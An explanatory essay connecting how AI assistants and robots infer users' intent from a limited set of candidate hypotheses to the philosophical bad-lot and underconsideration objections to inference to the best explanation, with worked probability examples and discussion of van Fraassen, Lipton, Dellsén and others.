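# When the true intent is missing from an AI system's hypothesis space

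## Inferring what someone wants from a set of candidates

Intent inference means using what a person says and does to work out what they want. A household robot does this when someone pushes its arm off course, and an AI assistant does it whenever a request leaves something unsaid. The *intent* is what a user or designer wants from the system, including conditions they did not state. Because a system cannot observe intent directly, it compares possible intents, estimates how well each one fits the evidence, and acts on the one that fits best.

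The weakness of this procedure is that the candidates may not include the right intent. Philosophers of science have raised the same problem about choosing between theories and call it the bad-lot objection.

Suppose a user gives an assistant a forty-page document and types "shorten this report". The assistant considers two explanations, that the user has to meet a page limit or that the user wants a version for a lay reader. The user is actually about to share the report with another company and used "shorten" loosely to mean removing the confidential material first. A ten-page summary could satisfy both intents the assistant considered and still contain the client price list.

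The *hypothesis space* is all the intents a system can represent. The *candidate set* is the intents it generates and compares in a given case, often far fewer. Here the candidate set has two members, and neither is the true intent, although any current language model could write the sentence "the user wants the confidential parts out".

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The usual formal account of the comparison is Bayesian. The system starts with a *prior*, the probability it gives to each intent before it sees the evidence. A *likelihood* links intents to behaviour: it is the probability that a person with a certain intent would say or do what this person did. Bayes' rule combines the two into a *posterior*, the probability of each intent after the evidence:

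P(θ | e) = P(e | θ) P(θ) / ( Σ P(e | θ′) P(θ′) )

Here θ (theta) stands for one candidate intent and e for the evidence, such as the words of a request or a push on a robot's arm. P(θ) is the prior, P(e | θ) is the likelihood and P(θ | e) is the posterior. The sum Σ runs over all candidates θ′, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. If intents vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum.

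Suppose the assistant assigns a prior of 0.6 to the user having a page limit and 0.4 to the user writing for a lay reader. The user then adds that the report is going to someone outside the company. Users with a page limit would seldom mention this (likelihood 0.1), while users writing for a lay reader would mention it more often (0.3). Multiplying priors by likelihoods gives 0.06 and 0.12, and dividing each by their sum, 0.18, gives posteriors of one third for the page limit and two thirds for the lay reader. The assistant therefore starts replacing technical terms. But a user worried about confidential material would be even more likely to mention an outside recipient. If the assistant had included that intent with a prior of 0.2 and a likelihood of 0.8, and scaled down the other two priors to fit, it would have been the most probable, at about 53 per cent. Because it was left out, all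 the probability went to the other two. The two-thirds figure assumes that one of the two listed intents is right, and the calculation doesn't test that assumption.

The likelihoods have to come from somewhere. For physical actions, roboticists often use the noisily rational model of human choice, also called the Boltzmann model because it borrows a formula from statistical physics. It assumes that people tend to choose what serves their intent, and that they make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use it to learn how a person wants a robot arm to move. Their version also takes in the arm's starting position and the robot's own movements. Without those it is:

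P(u | θ, β) = exp(−β C(u; θ)) / ( Σ exp(−β C(u′; θ)) )

Here u is the action the person chose, and u′ ranges over all the actions open to them. C(u; θ) is the cost of an action to someone with intent θ, which is low when the action serves that intent. β (beta), which ranges from zero to infinity, sets how closely the modelled person's choices follow costs. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, so behaviour carries no information about intent. As β grows, the modelled person comes closer to always choosing the lowest-cost action.

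The assistant might offer the user two drafts, one ten pages shorter and one in plainer language. If the shorter draft has a cost of 1 for a user with a page limit and the plainer one has a cost of 3, the model predicts that such a user will pick the shorter draft 88 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 99.8 per cent of the time when β is 3. This probability is the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

These methods can find the true intent only if it is in the hypothesis space with a prior above zero. This assumption is called *realizability*. As Bobu and colleagues observe, designers make it implicitly when they choose the class of cost functions that a robot can learn. Methods that keep a full probability distribution over objectives, instead of a single best guess, still make this assumption. They treat human input as evidence about which hypothesis is correct, without checking whether any of them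 is.

### How the true intent goes missing

Sometimes the system cannot represent the true intent. In one scenario from Bobu and colleagues, a person wants a household robot to carry cups close to the table. The robot's model of what people might care about includes distance to the table only for avoiding collisions. When the person pushes the arm down, no setting of the robot's parameters corresponds to the reason for the push, so the update can only shift probability among wrong objectives. The same happens when someone tries to teach careful handling of fragile objects to a robot that cannot represent fragility.

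This is the typical case for a robot with fixed features, the measurable quantities from which it builds every objective it can consider. Adding features helps, but Bobu and colleagues doubt that it solves the problem. Even a complex model may not cover everything people care about, and a robot that keeps recomputing its hypothesis space from new data risks overfitting to the latest observations.

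An intent can also have a prior of zero even though the robot can express it. Suppose the robot does measure its distance to the table, but its designers, who were thinking about scratches, allowed only objectives that reward staying away from it. The robot can then express "stay close to the table" but gives it a prior of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior, so the posterior is also zero, however many pushes the robot observes. The posterior looks the same as it would if the robot could not express the intent. This case is much easier to fix, though, because the designers only have to change the prior, not build a new feature.

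Language models mostly miss an intent because they don't propose it. They seldom lack the means to express an intent or rule one out completely, since a user can put most wants into words and a language model gives at least some small probability to nearly any sentence. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem. An assistance game is a formal model in which a robot helps a person whose goal only the person knows, and designers usually write down the possible goals in advance. Natural language could in principle represent any goal, but the resulting space is too large for a system to track a belief over all of it. Ma and colleagues therefore have a language model propose a limited number of goal sets from the dialogue, drop the unlikely ones and rank the rest. In one version, the model compares goal sets in pairs and the program counts wins and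 losses. A goal that the model never proposed is never compared, so the inference cannot select it, even if its prior probability was substantial and realizability holds.

Their method gets more chances to include the right goal, because it proposes goals again as the conversation goes on. In their grocery example, the shopper starts with "buy cake ingredients" and adds the condition "don't buy dairy" only after a question about other considerations. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) point out that language models often give a single answer to an ambiguous request, based on one interpretation, without mentioning the alternatives. A model that does this behaves as if its candidate set contained only one intent.

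The assistant with the forty-page report has this problem, and we can confirm it by asking the assistant directly whether the user might want confidential material removed. If it rates that intent as plausible, the intent was in its hypothesis space all along and the assistant failed to generate it. However, the type of system only loosely predicts the type of failure. A language model that has to sort every request into twelve fixed categories is in much the same position as the robot, however large its vocabulary.

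### Misunderstandings with the true intent on the list

Many misunderstandings occur even when the true intent is among the candidates. Ambiguity is the most familiar cause. Saparina and Lapata call a question ambiguous if it has several distinct interpretations that lead to different answers. One of their examples is the database request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", in which the budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. A system that has both readings among its candidates can ask which one the user means or, as Saparina and Lapata propose, give both answers, each next to its interpretation.

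Their training method shows how ambiguity and missing candidates overlap. On ambiguous questions, they reward a model for the share of known valid answers that its list covers, and on questions with one meaning, they penalise it for inventing others. They expect at most five interpretations, and the ambiguous questions in their two training datasets have a little over two answers on average. This kind of training pushes a model to generate readings it would otherwise omit, but only readings that appear in the annotations. A condition as particular as the user's worry about a price list may well not appear there.

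Poor ranking is a separate fault, in which the true intent is on the list and the evidence favours it, but the system still ranks another candidate first because its priors are far off or it weighs the evidence badly. Generating more candidates does not fix this and may make it worse.

The likelihood can be wrong as well. People who guide a robot arm with seven joints make errors that reflect the awkwardness of the arm more than any preference, and a robot with β set too high will treat those errors as deliberate. A wrong likelihood is hard to distinguish from a missing intent because the behaviour fits the model badly in both cases. Bobu and colleagues concede that a robot can also mistake a missing intent for noise when one of the available objectives explains the input fairly well. They expect this to happen more as hypothesis spaces become more expressive, and the only remedy they see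 is much more human input, enough that no single objective can explain all of it.

The table applies each of these failures to the request to shorten the report.

| Failure | What happens | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Intent not expressible | The assistant is a summarising tool with two settings, length and reading level | A way to represent confidentiality |
| Prior of zero | The developer has fixed in advance that "shorten" never concerns sensitive content | A different prior |
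| Intent never generated | The assistant could describe the intent but compares only a page limit and a lay reader | A wider search, or an open question to the user |
| Ambiguity | All three intents are on the list and the request fits them about equally | A question about which one the user means |
| Poor ranking | All three are on the list, the user has mentioned an outside recipient, and the page limit still comes first | Better priors or better use of the evidence |
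| Wrong model of behaviour | The user approves a draft without reading it, and the assistant counts this as strong evidence for the lay reader | A better model of how users react to drafts |

### Designers' intent and the documents that describe it

Designers also leave things out when they try to write down what they want as a reward function. A method called inverse reward design therefore treats the written function as evidence about the intended one. With language models, designers express their intent in text, through a developer's instructions for a particular product and the long documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave.

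The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, since replaced, told models to consider "the underlying intent and context" of instructions as well as their literal wording, and to take into account the goals of developers, users, third parties and OpenAI itself (OpenAI, 2025). In one example, a developer's instruction describes an agent that provides recipes and culinary advice, and a user asks it for the latest sports news. The model should steer back to cooking because the request violates the spirit of the instruction. The developer never wrote a rule about sports, so the model has to infer one, and it will be wrong if the developer would not have minded the request.

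The 2025 version also gave models something close to a prior, which was to generally assume that users have goals and preferences "similar to an average, reasonable human being". This spares people trivial questions but gives unusual wants little weight. If the intent was unclear, a model should give a robust answer or a safe guess, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. When acting as an agent, it should also limit any irreversible harm from a possible misunderstanding. This guidance assumes that the model has registered some uncertainty. An assistant that puts two thirds of its probability on the lay reader may see little reason to stop, especially since shortening a copy of a document looks harmless.

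OpenAI rewrote the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* justifies the change on the grounds that what models do has growing consequences, so they need to understand intentions to judge situations that their instructions do not address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the central passage. A model that follows only the letter of its instructions fails "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate". A model that privately decides what someone "really" wants also fails, because it substitutes its own judgement for the person's. The Spec applies the same approach to instructions from developers and OpenAI, including those in the Spec itself.

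Both warnings apply to the confidential report. The assistant would have to think of the user's worry without a prompt, and it should not then delete passages based on a guess. Under the Spec, it should raise the consideration and leave the decision to the user. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a new section on context gives similar guidance. Under that section, a model should keep what the user said separate from what the model inferred, and disclose an assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive. For instance, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user before paying if the bank details have changed.

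Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a comparable document called its constitution. Mowshowitz writes that the constitution emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI's Model Spec consists of principles and rules of action. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), and the company is testing new training methods to teach them its values.

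## The bad-lot and underconsideration arguments

*Inference to the best explanation* (IBE) means accepting the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain the evidence. Someone who comes home to an open front door, a broken lock and missing valuables concludes that a burglar broke in, because nothing else that comes to mind explains the scene as well. Scientists reason the same way about things they cannot observe. Dellsén recounts in *Explanatory Consolidation* (2021) that the early advocates of the germ theory of disease had no experiment that could show germs directly, so they argued from how much germs would explain, including fermentation and the spread of cholera.

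In the usual account of inference to the best explanation (IBE), a person first thinks of hypotheses that would explain the evidence and then accepts the one that explains it best. Philosophers disagree about what makes an explanation better, though most count simplicity, the range of facts it covers and its fit with what people already know. Elliott (2021), in *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism*, argues that IBE cannot direct us both to the hypothesis with the most of these virtues and to the one that would, if true, best explain the evidence. The bad-lot objection applies whichever standard is right, because it concerns hypotheses the person never considered.

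### Van Fraassen's objection

David Armstrong, who used IBE to argue that laws of nature are real features of the world, thought that inferring the best explanation was simply part of being rational. Bas van Fraassen, in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), disagreed. His argument has five steps:

1. IBE selects from the hypotheses that people have actually proposed. Nobody can compare these with hypotheses that no one has proposed.
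2. The proposed hypotheses may all be false, in which case the winner is only "the best of a bad lot".
3. To believe a hypothesis is at least to consider it more likely to be true than not.
4. The comparison shows only that the winner is better than its actual rivals.
5. To believe the winner, a person must therefore already think that the truth is more likely than not to be among the proposed hypotheses.

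Step 5 states the extra premise that IBE needs. A little probability theory shows why it is unavoidable. Let H be the best hypothesis in a set and let X be the claim that the set contains the truth. If H is true then so is X, which gives:

P(H) = P(H | X) P(X)

Suppose a detective has three suspects, and the evidence makes one of them 90 per cent likely to be guilty if the culprit is among the three. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that the culprit is among them, the leading suspect is 45 per cent likely to be guilty, and the detective should not yet believe that this suspect did it. The detective can get the 90 per cent figure by comparing the suspects, but needs some other basis for estimating the chance that the culprit is among them.

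For van Fraassen, coming to believe something because it explains a lot doesn't make a person irrational. He thinks the irrationality begins when they adopt IBE as a rule, and gets worse if they think the rule binds everyone. His argument also doesn't require bad lots to be common. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), a reply to the philosopher Stathis Psillos that van Fraassen co-wrote, stresses that the claim is only that the lot may well be bad, not that it probably is.

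### Privilege, force majeure and retrenchment

Van Fraassen anticipated three replies. One, which he calls *privilege*, is that people are naturally disposed to hit on the right range of hypotheses. One could defend this by arguing that a species as successful as ours must have evolved minds fitted to the world. Van Fraassen answers that natural selection favours what succeeded in the past, whereas a new theory has to succeed in the future. The moths of industrial England became dark because the light ones were more vulnerable, not because moths began to have more dark offspring. Alvin Plantinga suggested a religious defence, that a God who made people in his own image would have made them good at guessing explanations. Van Fraassen replies that a God who enabled people to tell love from lust need not have given them any talent for theorising about quarks.

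*Force majeure* is the plea that we have to choose from the hypotheses we have. Van Fraassen accepts that circumstances can force people to act on the best available option, but not that they can force anyone to believe it is a good one. He borrows an example from William James, in which a walker in the mountains must either jump a crevasse or spend the night in the open, and either a fall or exposure would almost certainly be fatal. She jumps, which would be reasonable even if she thought her chances were very low. Similarly, scientists who stake their careers on a theory may think their lives well spent if they advance science by showing where it fails, so their choice of theory does not show that they believe it is true.

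In *retrenchment*, the defender of IBE no longer claims that the best explanation is true, only that explanatory power is a mark of truth and should raise a hypothesis's probability. Van Fraassen replies with a much stronger argument than the original objection. Many theories, most of them never formulated, probably explain the evidence at least as well as our best one. They contradict each other about matters beyond the evidence, so most of them are false. The only thing we know about our own theory that bears on its truth is that it belongs to this class, so we should treat it as a random member and think it improbable.

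Armstrong suspected van Fraassen of not being entirely serious about this argument. Van Fraassen admitted he thought he knew what was wrong with it, but his diagnosis came from a theory of knowledge in which rules like IBE have no standing, so he did not think IBE's defenders could use it. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had tried to link explanation to truth through simplicity, arguing that if the universe is simple, simple theories are more likely to be true. Van Fraassen replies that a simple whole can have very complicated parts. For example, the living descendants of the medieval writer Geoffrey of Monmouth are easy to define by their ancestry but very hard to pick out by where they live or what blood type they have.

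Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, attacks the first step of the random-member argument. Logic guarantees that other theories entail the same data, but a theory can entail data without explaining them well, as when someone adds superfluous parts to a good theory. The history of science shows that scientists are fallible, but Iranzo thinks this usually matters less than the details of a particular explanation and its evidence. He concludes that van Fraassen's pessimism is a non sequitur, since the mere possibility of a better explanation does not make belief in the present one unjustified. This works well against the claim that our best theory is probably false. It is less effective against the version that Ladyman and colleagues defend, because a person who relies on IBE alone still has no reason to think that the truth is among the theories considered.

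Van Fraassen grants that someone who already thinks the truth lies among certain alternatives, and wants to pick one, will pick the one they consider best. But he argues that they need not believe it. Suppose that one of six horses will probably win a race, and that No. 1 is the best of the six. Its chance of winning may still be well under a half. If a great cheer goes up at the finish, the best explanation may be that No. 1 has won, but an onlooker who turned away before the end has no more reason than before to believe that it did.

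### The argument from underconsideration

Peter Lipton's *Is the Best Good Enough?* (1993) restates the objection as an argument with two premises. Lipton called this the argument from *underconsideration* and intended to refute it.

- *The ranking premise.* Testing shows scientists which of the theories they have generated is likeliest to be true, and it does so very reliably. It does not show how likely that theory is.
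- *The no-privilege premise.* Scientists have no reason to suppose that their way of generating theories makes it likely that a true one is among them.

So the best theory may be true, but scientists can never have good reason to believe it. Lipton compares such a belief to being sure that Jones will win the Olympics when all one knows is that Jones is the fastest miler in Britain.

The ranking premise is generous in allowing that scientists will probably rank a true theory first if they have generated one. They could then make steady progress, with each new theory more likely to be true than the one it replaced. Lipton thinks this would still leave them unable to do much of what they do. A doctor deciding whether to give a drug with serious side effects needs to know how likely it is to cure the patient, not just that it is more likely to do so than any other drug. Similarly, a scientist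 deciding whether to develop the best available theory or look for another needs some idea of how good that theory is.

Lipton points out that the argument applies to any method that only compares the theories on hand, not just IBE. It is also a problem for van Fraassen's own philosophy of science, constructive empiricism, which says that science aims at *empirically adequate* theories, meaning theories that are right about everything observable. Scientists have no more reason to think they have come up with an empirically adequate theory than a true one.

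Underconsideration is easy to confuse with *underdetermination*, the claim that every theory has a rival that the same evidence supports equally well. Lipton separates them by asking what would happen if scientists knew every possible theory. Underconsideration would no longer be a problem, because the true theory would be among the candidates and scientists who rank theories reliably would find it. The true theory could still be tied with a false one, however, so underdetermination would remain.

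Kyle Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives rests on history. Stanford collected cases in which scientists accepted the best theory they had before anyone had conceived of the one we now think is right. Dellsén reports that one of these cases is Darwin's acceptance of pangenesis, his own theory of heredity. Such cases give scientists a reason to doubt that the truth is among their theories, whereas Lipton's no-privilege premise is only that they lack a reason to expect it there.

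### Comparing a theory with its negation

Lipton's first reply is that scientists need only a list that must contain the truth, such as a theory and its negation, rather than a complete list of theories. For example, either a certain particle exists or it does not, and scientists do compare claims of this kind. If they rank reliably and rank the theory above its negation, the theory is more likely to be true than not.

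A sceptic could restrict the ranking premise to *contraries*, theories that cannot both be true but can both be false. Lipton answers that ranking contraries already ranks a theory against its negation. Suppose scientists find that a theory T1 ranks below a contrary, T2. T2 entails that T1 is false, so not-T1 also ranks above T1. If instead they find a theory T3 that entails T1 and ranks above not-T1, then T1 also ranks above not-T1.

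Another possible response is that the negation nearly always ranks higher, perhaps because a boring claim like "some planets do not move in ellipses" is always more likely to be true than an interesting one like "all planets move in ellipses." Lipton replies that this reduces the argument to the observation that scientists seldom think of interesting truths. He adds that scientists often do rank the interesting claim first, and if their rankings are reliable, those claims are probably true.

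Dellsén rejects this whole line of reply in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* (2017). He compares the break-in hypothesis with its negation, which says that it is not the case that someone broke in, stole the belongings and made the mess. The negation doesn't explain the broken lock or anything else, so if we rank by quality of explanation, the break-in wins automatically. So does every other hypothesis that explains the scene at all, including the hypothesis that a poltergeist wrecked the house.

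The indirect comparisons don't help either. Finding a better theory T2 tells us something about T1, but T1 is then no longer the best theory, so nobody would infer it. If a detective worries that her leading suspect is the best of a bad lot and then finds a more plausible one, she has the same worry about the new suspect. T3 only adds detail to T1. If we can't usefully compare "there was a break-in" with its negation, the same is true of "there was a break-in at three o'clock". Khalifa, who also defends the underconsideration argument in *Default Privilege and Bad Lots* (2010), accused Lipton of making scientists rank incoherently, but Dellsén thinks this misreads Lipton.

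Lipton's ranking premise is about likelihood of truth, not quality of explanation, so a defender might compare the probabilities of a theory and its negation directly. But the negation includes every theory that no one has formulated, so giving it a probability requires giving one to a *catch-all*, the hypothesis that none of the listed candidates is true. Under the no-privilege premise, scientists have no way to judge how likely the catch-all is. Lipton's reply works only if they can, which is the point in dispute.

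### Does reliable ranking require true background theories?

Lipton's second reply is that the two premises contradict each other. Scientists rank new theories with the help of theories they already accept, which affect how they understand their instruments, how they describe the data and which ideas they find plausible. The rankings can be reliable only if most of these background theories are at least approximately true. But the background theories were themselves ranked first among earlier candidates, so those candidates must often have included a true theory. Under the no-privilege premise, scientists have no reason to suppose this.

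Lipton supports this with two imaginary scientific communities that have always ranked theories equally well. One was lucky and came up with true theories, the other only with wildly false ones. The lucky community would now be much better at ranking new theories, because reliability depends on the content of the background theories and not only on how carefully people chose them. In Lipton's view, even moderately reliable ranking requires some privilege.

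Dellsén finds two meanings of "reliable ranker" in Lipton's argument. The term might mean someone who ranks theories by how well the total evidence supports them. Critics of IBE can grant that scientists do this, since evidence can be misleading and people could do it very well with a false background. The term might instead mean someone who ranks theories by how close they are to the truth. That does require a largely true background, but scientists cannot do it when their evidence is poor. In the early twentieth century, the evidence arguably favoured fixed continents over Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, partly because continents did not seem able to move as fast as the theory predicted. Geologists who went by the evidence ranked the false theory first, and new data did not reverse the order until the 1950s or 1960s. Lipton's argument seems to work only because it switches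 between these meanings.

Dellsén also notes that critics need not accept that scientists arrived at their background theories through IBE. Van Fraassen seems to think that philosophers invented this rule and that scientists do not follow it.

Psillos similarly defended IBE by arguing that background knowledge narrows the field to good candidates. Iranzo replies that this background came from an earlier set of candidates, which came from a still earlier set, so van Fraassen's question comes up again at every stage. Good hypotheses have also come from outside the accepted background. Einstein's idea that light comes in quanta, for example, conflicted with the wave theory, which was established physics at the time.

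Iranzo also objects to Lipton that scientists usually compare only two or three hypotheses, so chance alone would put the truest one first a half or a third of the time. One good ranking is therefore little evidence about the background theories. A long run of good rankings would be harder to attribute to luck, but it would support only a general presumption in favour of science, without showing which theories to trust. Lipton himself allows that scientists sometimes fail to think of anything even approximately correct. So even if his argument succeeds, someone assessing a single inference still needs a reason to think it is typical.

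### Whether a rule of inference can be blamed for bad input

*Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?* (Schupbach 2013) defends IBE by distinguishing the form of an inference from its content. *Modus ponens* has the form "if p then q; p; therefore q", and its content is whatever replaces the letters. False premises can easily lead to a false conclusion, but this isn't a flaw in modus ponens, which is only meant to preserve truth. Schupbach says the same of IBE. Suppose that Bill comes home late, knocking things over and slurring his words, and the candidate explanations are that he is drunk, that he has suddenly developed a cognitive disorder and that he is pretending. This list is the content of the inference, so if it omits the truth, the fault lies with whoever drew it up rather than with IBE.

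Dellsén replies with another list of hypotheses. Someone hears scratching and little feet in the wall, and their cheese disappears. They consider three explanations: an elaborate prank, hallucinations combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of these, but it is very unlikely, because the obvious explanation is a mouse. The inference has two true premises, that the cheese has gone and that the prank is the best explanation on the list. The hypotheses on the list are not premises, so they can be false without making any premise false. Inference to the best explanation has led from true premises to an improbable conclusion, which modus ponens never does.

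Schupbach could say that a fair test of IBE assumes that the list of hypotheses contains the truth. Dellsén thinks that such a test would pass some terrible inferences. Suppose that a source has proposed ten hypotheses and investigators have refuted nine. If we assume that at least one of the ten is true, the tenth must be, and we would trust a source that has been wrong nine times.

Schupbach also considers whether his defence implicitly adds a third premise, that the set includes a true hypothesis. He suggests that the premise may have been there all along, because people are unlikely to infer the best explanation unless they are already convinced that one of the options is true. This is very close to van Fraassen's claim in step 5. With the premise included, IBE is a respectable form of inference, but anyone who uses it needs independent support for the premise.

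### Requiring the best explanation to be good enough

Most defenders of IBE have instead changed the rule, but they have not agreed on a replacement. *Abductive Reasoning in Science* (Dellsén 2024) notes that accounts of IBE still differ on how to make the slogan "inference to the best explanation" precise.

The most popular change is to require that the best explanation also be good enough. Alan Musgrave asked for a "satisfactory" explanation and Lipton for a "sufficiently good" one. Iranzo similarly argues that the quality of an explanation justifies belief in it, regardless of how many rivals it has beaten. He judges quality by the variety of facts the explanation covers, its simplicity, its analogy with familiar explanations and how little it disturbs existing beliefs. To illustrate variety, seeing a man in a black suit and white collar every morning adds little support to the hypothesis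 that he is a Catholic priest, but discovering that he knows Latin adds a lot.

One of the three problems Dellsén raises for a threshold of this kind is that no one can measure how good an explanation is in absolute terms. Astronomers could see that the sun-centred model of the solar system was simpler than the earth-centred one, but no one has a scale for measuring how simple either model is on its own, let alone a total score for all explanatory virtues.

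Another problem comes from the history of optics. Between 1815 and 1818 Augustin Fresnel developed a theory of light as a transverse wave, one that oscillates at right angles to its direction of travel. It explained more than Newton's particle theory and correctly predicted a bright spot at the center of a disc's shadow. If Newton's theory had once been good enough to accept, Fresnel's better theory should have passed the same threshold at once. Yet the physicist David Brewster, who agreed that it was the better theory, would use it only as a "temporary auxiliary", and it took until the early 1840s for nearly everyone to accept its core.

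The third problem is where to set the threshold. If it is so high that only the best possible explanation can pass, there is no point in comparing the available ones. If it is lower, an explanation can pass when there is a better one that no one has thought of, which is the original problem.

Dellsén proposes that an explanation becomes good enough over time, through what he calls *explanatory consolidation*. Scientists ask why a hypothesis beats all its available rivals. The optimistic answer is that no better explanation is possible, and the pessimistic answer is that a better one exists but nobody has formulated it. One of these must be true, so the two answers cannot themselves be a bad lot. New evidence favours the optimistic answer if the hypothesis explains it, because any rival would have to explain it too. After the 1919 eclipse observations, for example, a rival to general relativity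 also had to account for the bending of light around the sun, which made one harder to devise. Long, unsuccessful searches for a better theory also favour the optimistic answer.

This looks like Lipton's comparison of a theory with its negation, but the pessimistic answer does explain why the hypothesis is ahead. The drawback is delay, which in Fresnel's case meant more than a decade. Failed searches are also informative only if people could have found the better theory, since otherwise they will fail however long they look.

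### Restricting when the rule applies

Davey thinks the fault lies in how philosophers have stated IBE. In *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, he describes a man who wakes up to a messy kitchen and blames the one of his two flatmates he is angry with. He doesn't consider the other flatmate, although on calm reflection he would find that explanation equally likely. His own explanation is plausible enough to pass a modest threshold of quality, and it has no competitors because he has thought of no others, but he still isn't justified in believing it. Requiring him to consider a minimum number of hypotheses doesn't help, because he might list seven in his anger and still leave out the other flatmate.

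Davey calls this an *easy* bad lot, because the man has not properly tried to think of alternatives. The remedy is to require a justified belief that the hypothesis is the best of all *easily available* explanations, including those he could find by reflecting a little or asking an expert.

In a *hard* bad lot, people have made every reasonable effort and still should not believe the best available explanation. For example, someone might search a large forest for Bigfoot at a time when even experts know very little about its wildlife. If they see no sign of it after many searches by day and night and with hidden cameras, the best available explanation is that Bigfoot does not exist. But people keep discovering surprising things about the forest. They might yet learn that its animals are extraordinarily good at fleeing, or that much more of it is habitable than anyone supposed. The searcher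 therefore cannot be confident that this explanation will still be the best next year.

Davey's final rule is therefore that a person may infer a hypothesis if they are justified in believing that it is the best of all easily available explanations and that it would remain the best if scientific inquiry continued freely. Davey includes "freely" so that a dictator can't make a theory credible by banning research. He accepts the odd consequence that if an asteroid destroyed the forest, people could more easily be justified in believing that Bigfoot had never existed, because nobody could collect more evidence.

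The second condition requires a forecast about hypotheses that no one has imagined. Davey thinks such forecasts are sometimes possible, and draws on Deborah Mayo's idea of a *severe test*, one that a false hypothesis would very probably fail. A severe test can count against rivals that nobody has listed, just as a detective can rule out every suspect over six feet tall without interviewing them. Jean Perrin used similar reasoning to study Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. A cause outside the liquid would make the particles move in a coordinated pattern, and Perrin found no such pattern.

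Davey admits that his account faces what he calls the redundancy objection. If a hypothesis has survived a severe test, that may be enough to believe it, and IBE then adds nothing. He had already argued in *On Inferring Explanations and Inference to the Best Explanation* that people often do better to infer an explanation directly from the evidence. Woodward (2025) goes further in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, arguing that IBE is not defensible and contrasting it with inference to the only explanation. Van Fraassen could also point out that Davey's second condition plays much the same role as the extra premise in step 5, because anyone who can meet it already knows something about the hypotheses outside the set.

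### Settling for a weaker conclusion

Other philosophers accept the premises of IBE but draw a weaker conclusion from them. Theo Kuipers concludes that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its competitors. Dov Gabbay and John Woods conclude only that we may conjecture the best explanation. Dellsén suggests that when several explanations are plausible, we should infer only what the best of them have in common. For instance, the leading theories about the origin of life differ on which molecule came first, but in each of the best four it was a nucleic acid. This approach guards against picking the wrong theory from those considered, but if all of them are wrong, what they share may be wrong too.

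In *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality* (2021), Michael Shaffer argues that people can rationally accept the best explanation anyone has formulated until a better one comes along. An ideal reasoner would know every possible theory, but Shaffer thinks it is unfair to hold real people to that standard. He takes van Fraassen to claim that the truth is always more likely to lie outside the set of available theories than inside it, a stronger claim than Ladyman and colleagues think the objection needs. Davey agrees that the best available theory deserves special attention, but objects that accepting a theory in this sense is not the same as believing it, and van Fraassen's objection was about belief.

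Schupbach worries that such proposals change the subject, because people do believe explanations outright and philosophers should ask whether they are right to. Lipton's drug example illustrates another problem with the weaker conclusions. A doctor who knows only that a drug is the best available treatment cannot tell whether its likely benefit is worth the side effects.

Dellsén's preferred option in *Reactionary Responses* goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce, who called explanatory reasoning *abduction*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), the term originally referred to the role of explanation in generating hypotheses, but most philosophers now use it for the role of explanation in justifying them, often as another name for IBE. On Dellsén's Peircean reading, IBE identifies a working hypothesis, the one to investigate next. A bad lot threatens this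 kind of inference much less, since an investigator has to start somewhere and can do no better than the best hypothesis on hand. This reading also fits van Fraassen's description of scientists who commit themselves to a theory without believing it. Its drawback is that IBE no longer justifies belief. Investigators who later come to believe their working hypothesis need further grounds for it, such as a severe test or a long search that turned up nothing better.

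## Whether the arguments apply to inferring a person's intent

An assistant that acts on its best guess about a user is already treating the guess as a working hypothesis. How often the guess is right depends on whether the true intent was among the candidates and, if it was, whether the assistant ranked it first:

P(top candidate is the true intent) = P(true intent is on the list) × P(true intent ranks first | it is on the list)

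The first factor on the right is coverage. The equation has the same form as the one for the detective's suspects, but here it describes a system's record over many requests. If coverage is 0.60 and the system ranks the true intent first in 95 per cent of the cases where it is on the list, the system is right 57 per cent of the time (0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57). It may still report a confidence of 0.95, because its posterior assigns probability only to the candidates on its list. That figure would be accurate for the requests where the list contained the true intent.

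Perfect ranking would only bring this system up to 0.60, whereas raising coverage to 0.80 would bring it to 0.76. The gain from higher coverage might be smaller in practice, because a longer list also contains more plausible mistakes, but ranking would have to fall below about 0.71 before the longer list did worse than the original.

The underconsideration argument has a premise about each of these factors. The ranking premise is a concession that the second is high, and the no-privilege premise is that no one has reason to think the first is high.

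### How well language models rank explanations

Language models do worse on tests of choosing between explanations than the ranking premise assumes. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on abductive tasks, some of which supply the candidate explanations. When asked which of two sentences explained how a short everyday story got from its beginning to its end, the best models were right 87.2 per cent of the time, compared with 91.4 per cent for people. On longer murder mysteries, the best model scored 68.0 per cent and people scored 92.1 per cent. The newest model tested was GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced, so current scores may be higher. A long conversation with a user is more like the mysteries than the short stories, because the clues to what the user wants are scattered through it.

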